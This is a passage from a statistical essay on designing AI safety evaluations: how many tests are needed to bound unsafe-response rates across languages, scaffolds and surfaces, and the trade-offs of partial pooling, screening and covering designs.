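These shares aren't directly comparable with Bulut's, which leave out task difficulty and the chance variation in single answers. A rough comparison is possible if we count only the variation from the model, the scaffold and their interaction. In Gringras's data, the model accounts for about 60% of this variation, and the scaffold and the interaction for about 20% each. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the model accounts for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the interaction for 5%. So the interaction seems to matter more for these safety tests than for coding, although the two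 studies measured it on different scales and Gringras had only six models.

DeepSeek's rate of safe answers on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, so the 0.5% does not mean that scaffolds hardly affect safety. Both figures are correct, for two reasons.

Each answer is either safe or unsafe, and most of the variance is between answers within the same condition. Suppose two scaffolds have unsafe rates of 1% and 5%, with equal numbers of tests. The overall rate is 3%, so the total variance is $0.03 \times 0.97 = 0.0291$. Each scaffold's rate is 2 percentage points from the average, so the variance between scaffolds is $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. The choice of scaffold therefore explains only 1.4% of the variance, even though unsafe answers are five times as common with one scaffold as with the other.

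The other reason is that a scaffold's share of the variance measures its average effect over all models and benchmarks. Suppose six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks make 96 cells, and the unsafe rate is 50% in one cell and 2% in the other 95. The scaffold with the bad cell averages 4% over its 24 cells, and the other three average 2%. The variance between scaffolds is then 0.000075 out of a total of about 0.0244, or 0.3%. A scaffold share as small as the one Gringras reports could therefore occur even if one model in one scaffold gave unsafe responses half the time on one benchmark. Variance shares help testers decide which facet to sample more widely, but they can't rule out a dangerous cell.

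### Borrowing strength from other conditions

When testers have only a little data on each condition, separate rates are noisy, but a single pooled rate hides real differences between conditions. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates a rate for each condition but pulls the estimates towards a common mean, more strongly for conditions with fewer tests.

Suppose earlier tests show that unsafe rates across languages average 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. In a common model (the beta-binomial), this knowledge counts as much as 100 extra prompts with 2 unsafe responses. If a new language has $x$ unsafe responses to $n$ prompts, its partially pooled rate is

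$$\frac{x + 2}{n + 100}$$

which gives these results:

| Result in the new language | Rate on its own | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 unsafe | 0% | 1.3% |
| 1 of 50 unsafe | 2% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 50 unsafe | 10% | 4.7% |
| 100 of 1,000 unsafe | 10% | 9.3% |

The top row shows one advantage of partial pooling, since 50 prompts are too few to conclude that a language has no unsafe responses. If new languages resemble the earlier ones, partial pooling is also more accurate on average. With 50 prompts per language, the typical error is 2.0 percentage points for separate rates and 1.1 for partially pooled ones. The evidence from earlier languages counts for 100 prompts because of how much those languages varied. If they had varied more, it would have counted for fewer prompts and the pull would have been weaker.

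*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the UK AI Security Institute built for this kind of analysis. The software fits hierarchical models, in which prompts belong to topics, topics to broader domains and so on, and estimates at each level can draw on data from the others. The institute designed it partly for agent tests, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and testers may have fewer than 20 results per condition. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark. Their estimates of the benefit from extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a standard resampling method.

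In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues say the 78% overstates Claude's performance, but that is true only if coding and reasoning should count equally.

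Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is riskier. They treat two systems as equivalent if one system's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. Applied to languages, this rule makes a finding of equivalence more likely when one language has a small sample. Suppose 40 of 2,000 English prompts and 1 of 20 Korean prompts get unsafe responses. The Korean interval runs from below 1% to above 20%, so it contains the English one, and the languages count as equivalent. They would not pass an equivalence test with a fixed margin.

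Keller and colleagues at NIST use the same family of statistical models. They tested 22 leading language models on three general benchmarks, one of them multilingual, and found that these methods often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. They also require more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

NIST's statistical models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered each question more consistently in one set than in the other. In safety testing, an unsafe rate of 2% could mean that every harmful prompt works on 2% of attempts, or that 2% of prompts work every time. If every prompt works 2% of the time, someone who sends the same prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.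 If 2% of prompts always work, repeating a prompt doesn't help, but a working prompt can spread online and work for everyone.

### When partial pooling hides a bad cell

The 5-of-50 row in the table shows the danger of partial pooling. Suppose the language's true unsafe rate is 10%, and the developer won't release the product in any language with a rate above 5%. The rate estimated from that language alone correctly fails the test, but the partially pooled rate of 4.7% passes. Its 95% interval, about 2% to 8.5%, excludes the true rate.

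The calculation is correct given its assumptions. If unsafe rates across languages really do average 2% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a rate of 10% is extremely rare, and 5 failures in 50 are more likely to be bad luck in an ordinary language. But a safety tester is looking for the rare language in which the safeguards don't work, and such a language doesn't belong to the population that the model describes. The model's estimates are more accurate on average but less accurate for those languages.

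The starting assumptions can make this worse. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues' settings assume in advance that the odds of a correct answer typically differ between domains by only about 10%. Thousands of answers outweighed that assumption, but with only 50 prompts in a cell, the same settings could pull a bad result nearly all the way to the mean.

Testers can reduce the problem by pulling each condition's estimate towards the mean of similar conditions instead of the overall mean. If the new language has little text online, and earlier languages of that kind averaged 8%, the same calculation gives $(5+8)/150 = 8.7\%$. This only works if the testers have identified the right kind of similarity and already have data on such languages. For a language with no tests, the partially pooled estimate is the mean of its group, so the testers' choice of group determines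 the estimate.

A simpler precaution is to print the separate rate and the number of prompts next to every partially pooled estimate. A reader who sees 10% from 50 prompts beside a partially pooled estimate of 4.7% knows that the cell needs more testing. Another 950 prompts with the same failure rate would raise that estimate to 9.3%.

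## How much testing does a claim about every condition need?

To claim that the unsafe rate is below 1% in every combination of language, scaffold and surface, a developer has to test each combination separately, and every one has to pass.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger explains it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) using the example of upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for things like strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests the fabric against each standard at the 5% level, so a fabric that misses a standard has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests.

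People who run many tests usually need a stricter level for each one, because a single false alarm can spoil the result. That isn't necessary here, because a bad system gets through only if it passes every test. Suppose cell $j$ has a true unsafe rate of 1% or more. Then

$$P(\text{every cell passes}) \le P(\text{cell } j \text{ passes}) \le 5\%$$

and the tests in the other cells can only lower the risk of a false pass. The risk is highest when one cell just misses the limit and all the others are nearly perfect. The argument doesn't require the cells to be independent, so testers can translate one set of prompts into every language.

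This protection applies only to the claim about all the cells together. If a developer tests 120 cells and then advertises the ones that passed, it is making a separate claim about each one. Even if every cell had a true rate of exactly 1%, about six would pass by chance. Allowing a failed cell a second try also raises its chance of a false pass from 5% to almost 10%.

### The zero-failure bound

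The simplest test of one cell is to run $n$ prompts and pass the cell only if no response is unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is $r$ and the tests are independent, this happens with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the $3/n$ version to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can only rule out a disaster rate above about 6%.

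Ten languages, four scaffolds and three surfaces make 120 cells, and the number of tests grows quickly as the limit falls:

| Limit on the unsafe rate | Clean tests per cell | Tests for 120 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 35,880 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 359,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,594,720 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, which is enough for a 1% limit in one cell. The largest has 2,100, which is too few for a 0.1% limit. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size is sufficient for very rare harms, so developers need other kinds of evidence.

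The table assumes independent prompts. If testers write ten paraphrases of each request, and responses to paraphrases of the same request have a correlation of 0.1, a 1% limit requires about 430 prompts per cell instead of 299 under the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for this. When an expert attacker adapts each attempt to the last one, the whole series counts as one trial.

The judge's false alarms are a bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe system has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 tests without a flag. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust the limit to account for this in *Noisy but Valid*. If the judge also catches 90% of unsafe responses, it flags $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 99\% = 2.88\%$ of the responses from a system exactly at the 1% limit, so that becomes the limit on the flagged rate. Testers then have to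 tell 2.88% from the 2% expected of a perfectly safe system, which takes far more than 299 responses. It may be less work for people to read every flagged response, about six or seven per cell. The only remaining errors are then the unsafe responses the judge missed, and 332 tests per cell are enough to allow for those.

### Why good systems fail

A system with a true unsafe rate of 0.2% in every cell, one-fifth of a 1% limit, has only a $0.998^{299} \approx 55\%$ chance of passing one cell with no failures. On average it would fail 54 of the 120 cells, and it would almost never pass them all. To have an even chance of passing all 120 under the zero-failure rule, a system would need a true rate of about 0.002%, or one unsafe response in 52,000. That rate is about 500 times lower than the limit the rule is meant to enforce.

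Berger calls the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The zero-failure rule controls only the first. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, found a way to reject fewer good products at the same consumer's risk, but for measurements that follow a normal distribution. With counts of rare failures, the simplest remedy is to run more tests and allow a few failures. Each row below keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% or less for a 1% limit:

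| Tests per cell | Failures allowed | Chance that a 0.2% system passes one cell | Chance that it passes all 120 | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | almost none | 35,880 |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 9% | 125,880 |
| 1,441 | 8 | 99.7% | 71% | 172,920 |
| 1,693 | 10 | 99.9% | 91% | 203,160 |

So a good system can have a fair chance of passing, but at nearly six times the cost. (The chances of passing all 120 assume that results in different cells are independent. With translated prompts, failures tend to coincide, which makes passing all of them somewhat more likely.)

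Testers have to choose a row before they start. One failure in 473 tests would also satisfy a 1% limit. But if a tester plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 473, the chance of a false pass rises to about 7.6%.

### The average and the worst cell

Suppose all 35,880 tests come back clean. Pooled, they show that the equally weighted average rate across the 120 cells is below about 0.008%. But any single cell could still have a rate as high as 1%, because one cell at 1% and 119 at zero would average $1\%/120 \approx 0.008\%$. The pooled figure therefore adds nothing to what the developer knows about any single cell. To claim only that the average is below 1%, the developer could pick a cell at random for each test and would need just 299 clean tests in total.

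The claim a developer needs depends on who chooses the cell, and in deliberate misuse the user does. Suppose one cell has an unsafe rate of 20% and the other 119 have none. The average is 0.17%, but a person who has found the weak cell succeeds one time in five. The relevant figure is therefore the highest rate among the cells that person can reach. The claim might reasonably exclude a surface open only to a company's own staff, but it would have to cover a free chat app.

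When harm is accidental, people choose their language and product for reasons unrelated to the strength of the safeguards, so an average weighted by use gives a fair estimate of how often harm occurs overall. But the average understates the risk to someone who speaks only the language with the weak safeguards, since that person faces the high rate every time. I think a use-weighted average together with a looser limit for each cell is a sensible standard for accidental harm.

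A clean result covers only requests like the test prompts. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chat requests and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. This weakens claims about ordinary use. The implications for misuse are less clear, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

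### Ways to run fewer tests

Developers can cut the number of tests, but each way of doing so replaces some evidence with an assumption. These are the costs for a 1% limit with no failures allowed:

| Design | Tests | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test every cell fully | 35,880 | None about untested cells |
| Screen every cell with 50 tests, then confirm the suspicious ones | 6,000, plus confirmation | A bad cell shows a failure within 50 tests |
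| Cover every pair of conditions | 11,960 | No weakness needs a particular language, scaffold and surface all at once |
| Put 20 cells under a 1% limit and 100 under a 5% limit | 11,880 | Higher rates are tolerable in the 100 cells |
| Merge the three surfaces | 17,920, plus an equivalence test | Surfaces that match where testers compared them also match elsewhere |

Screening is good at finding bad systems early, because one confirmed bad cell is enough to reject the claim. Passing a screen is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. A cell with a true failure rate of 2% has a 36% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, and passing all 50 only rules out failure rates above about 6%.

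Recent papers use screening mostly for other purposes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) checks ten outputs from each group, then collects more human labels for the groups whose results look most variable. This works well for estimating an average, but a group with a 1% failure rate will show no failures in its first ten outputs 90% of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which compares models by human preference, collects a few judgments on every type of prompt and then concentrates on the most promising types. Its final test uses only the data collected after screening, so a lucky first result isn't counted twice. This method beat allocating judgments proportionally when the difference between models was concentrated in a few types of prompt, but did worse when the difference was spread evenly.

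Testers can also use earlier results to choose the next test. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) treat this as betting in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against whichever cell looks weakest. Suppose the claim is that no cell has an unsafe rate above 1%, and the auditor bets that the rate in that cell is 10%. Each unsafe response multiplies the stake by 10, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the auditor picks cells and whenever the auditor stops. Two unsafe responses in the first 18 tests would bring the stake to about 22, enough to reject the claim. An auditor who finds nothing can certify the system only by assuming that the search would have found a bad cell if there were one. Because the auditor searches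 for failures, the results can't be used to estimate an average rate.

**Covering pairs** means testing every language with every scaffold, every language on every surface and every scaffold on every surface, but not every combination of all three. Software testers call this plan a covering array, and *TestifAI* (2026) notes that it keeps the number of tests manageable without predicting how conditions interact. The plan needs at least $10 \times 4 = 40$ cells, the product of the sizes of the two largest factors, and 40 are enough. It would include GLM-5.3 in Codex, the pairing with the 77% harm rate, but it could miss a weakness that appears only in Korean, in one scaffold, on one surface.

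Some evidence supports assuming that most interactions are rare. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) audited fourteen models with 10,000 invented Indian personas and found that only a small minority of subgroups departed from the sum of their attributes' separate effects. Most of those involved the pairing of gender identity with sexual orientation. But the purpose of a limit on every cell is to catch that small minority. The audit's main test also had too little data to detect an interaction between caste and class, which a more targeted experiment found in 12 of 13 open models.

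The best direct check is *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety. It tested four small models on questions about images, combining each of 20 alterations to the image (such as blur) with each of 20 alterations to the text (such as typing errors). Running all 400 combinations showed what smaller test plans would have missed. The models answered some questions correctly under each alteration alone but incorrectly under at least one combination. For the two Qwen models, 25 tests per question chosen to cover pairs found 53% and 57% of these questions. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65% and 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. A developer could likewise test all 120 cells on one version of a model and use the results to decide where to look first in the next version, if it expects weak spots to persist.

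In safety testing, *ASTRAL* (2025) proposed covering combinations of topic, writing style and persuasion technique, and suggested adding language. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing harmful prompts for six models. Covering combinations of four features found about as many failures as choosing prompts at random. A search that built new prompts from the most successful earlier ones had, on average, 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative. The search is clearly better for finding failures, but its failure rate shouldn't be read as the rate of unsafe responses to ordinary harmful requests.

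Some developers use a related design from agriculture and industry, the fractional factorial. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four optional components of a coding agent in 8 of their 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single component could not be confused with the effect of a pair of components. The tested half left out the combination predicted from the results to be best, so the researchers had to add it separately. When a safety claim relies on this design, the untested half could just as easily contain the least safe combination.

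**Tiers** are the most transparent of these designs, because the developer can state both limits. A 5% limit takes only 59 clean tests per cell. Like the language tiers that the Frontier Model Forum proposes, these tiers suit accidental harm better than misuse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a separate programme for misuse, in which testers search freely for attacks and then turn the successful ones into repeatable tests. Some evaluators leave cells out. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) planned to test 50 selected agent configurations instead of the full grid, partly because of cost, and completed 47.

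**Merging** saves less than it seems to. Suppose the developer shows that unsafe rates on the three surfaces differ by less than 0.5 percentage points. If the average were just under 1%, one surface could still be at 1.33%, so the developer has to show that the average is below 0.67%. That takes 448 clean tests for each of the 40 combinations of language and scaffold, or 17,920 tests. The developer also has to run the equivalence test. With true rates of 0.2%, it needs roughly 1,400 tests per cell for a good chance of success, several times more than testing the cell directly against the 1% limit. Checking just four combinations of language and scaffold on all three surfaces adds about 16,800 tests, which uses up nearly all the saving. Merging is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the finding for later versions of the model, but the finding may not hold for them because an update can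 change one surface without changing the others.
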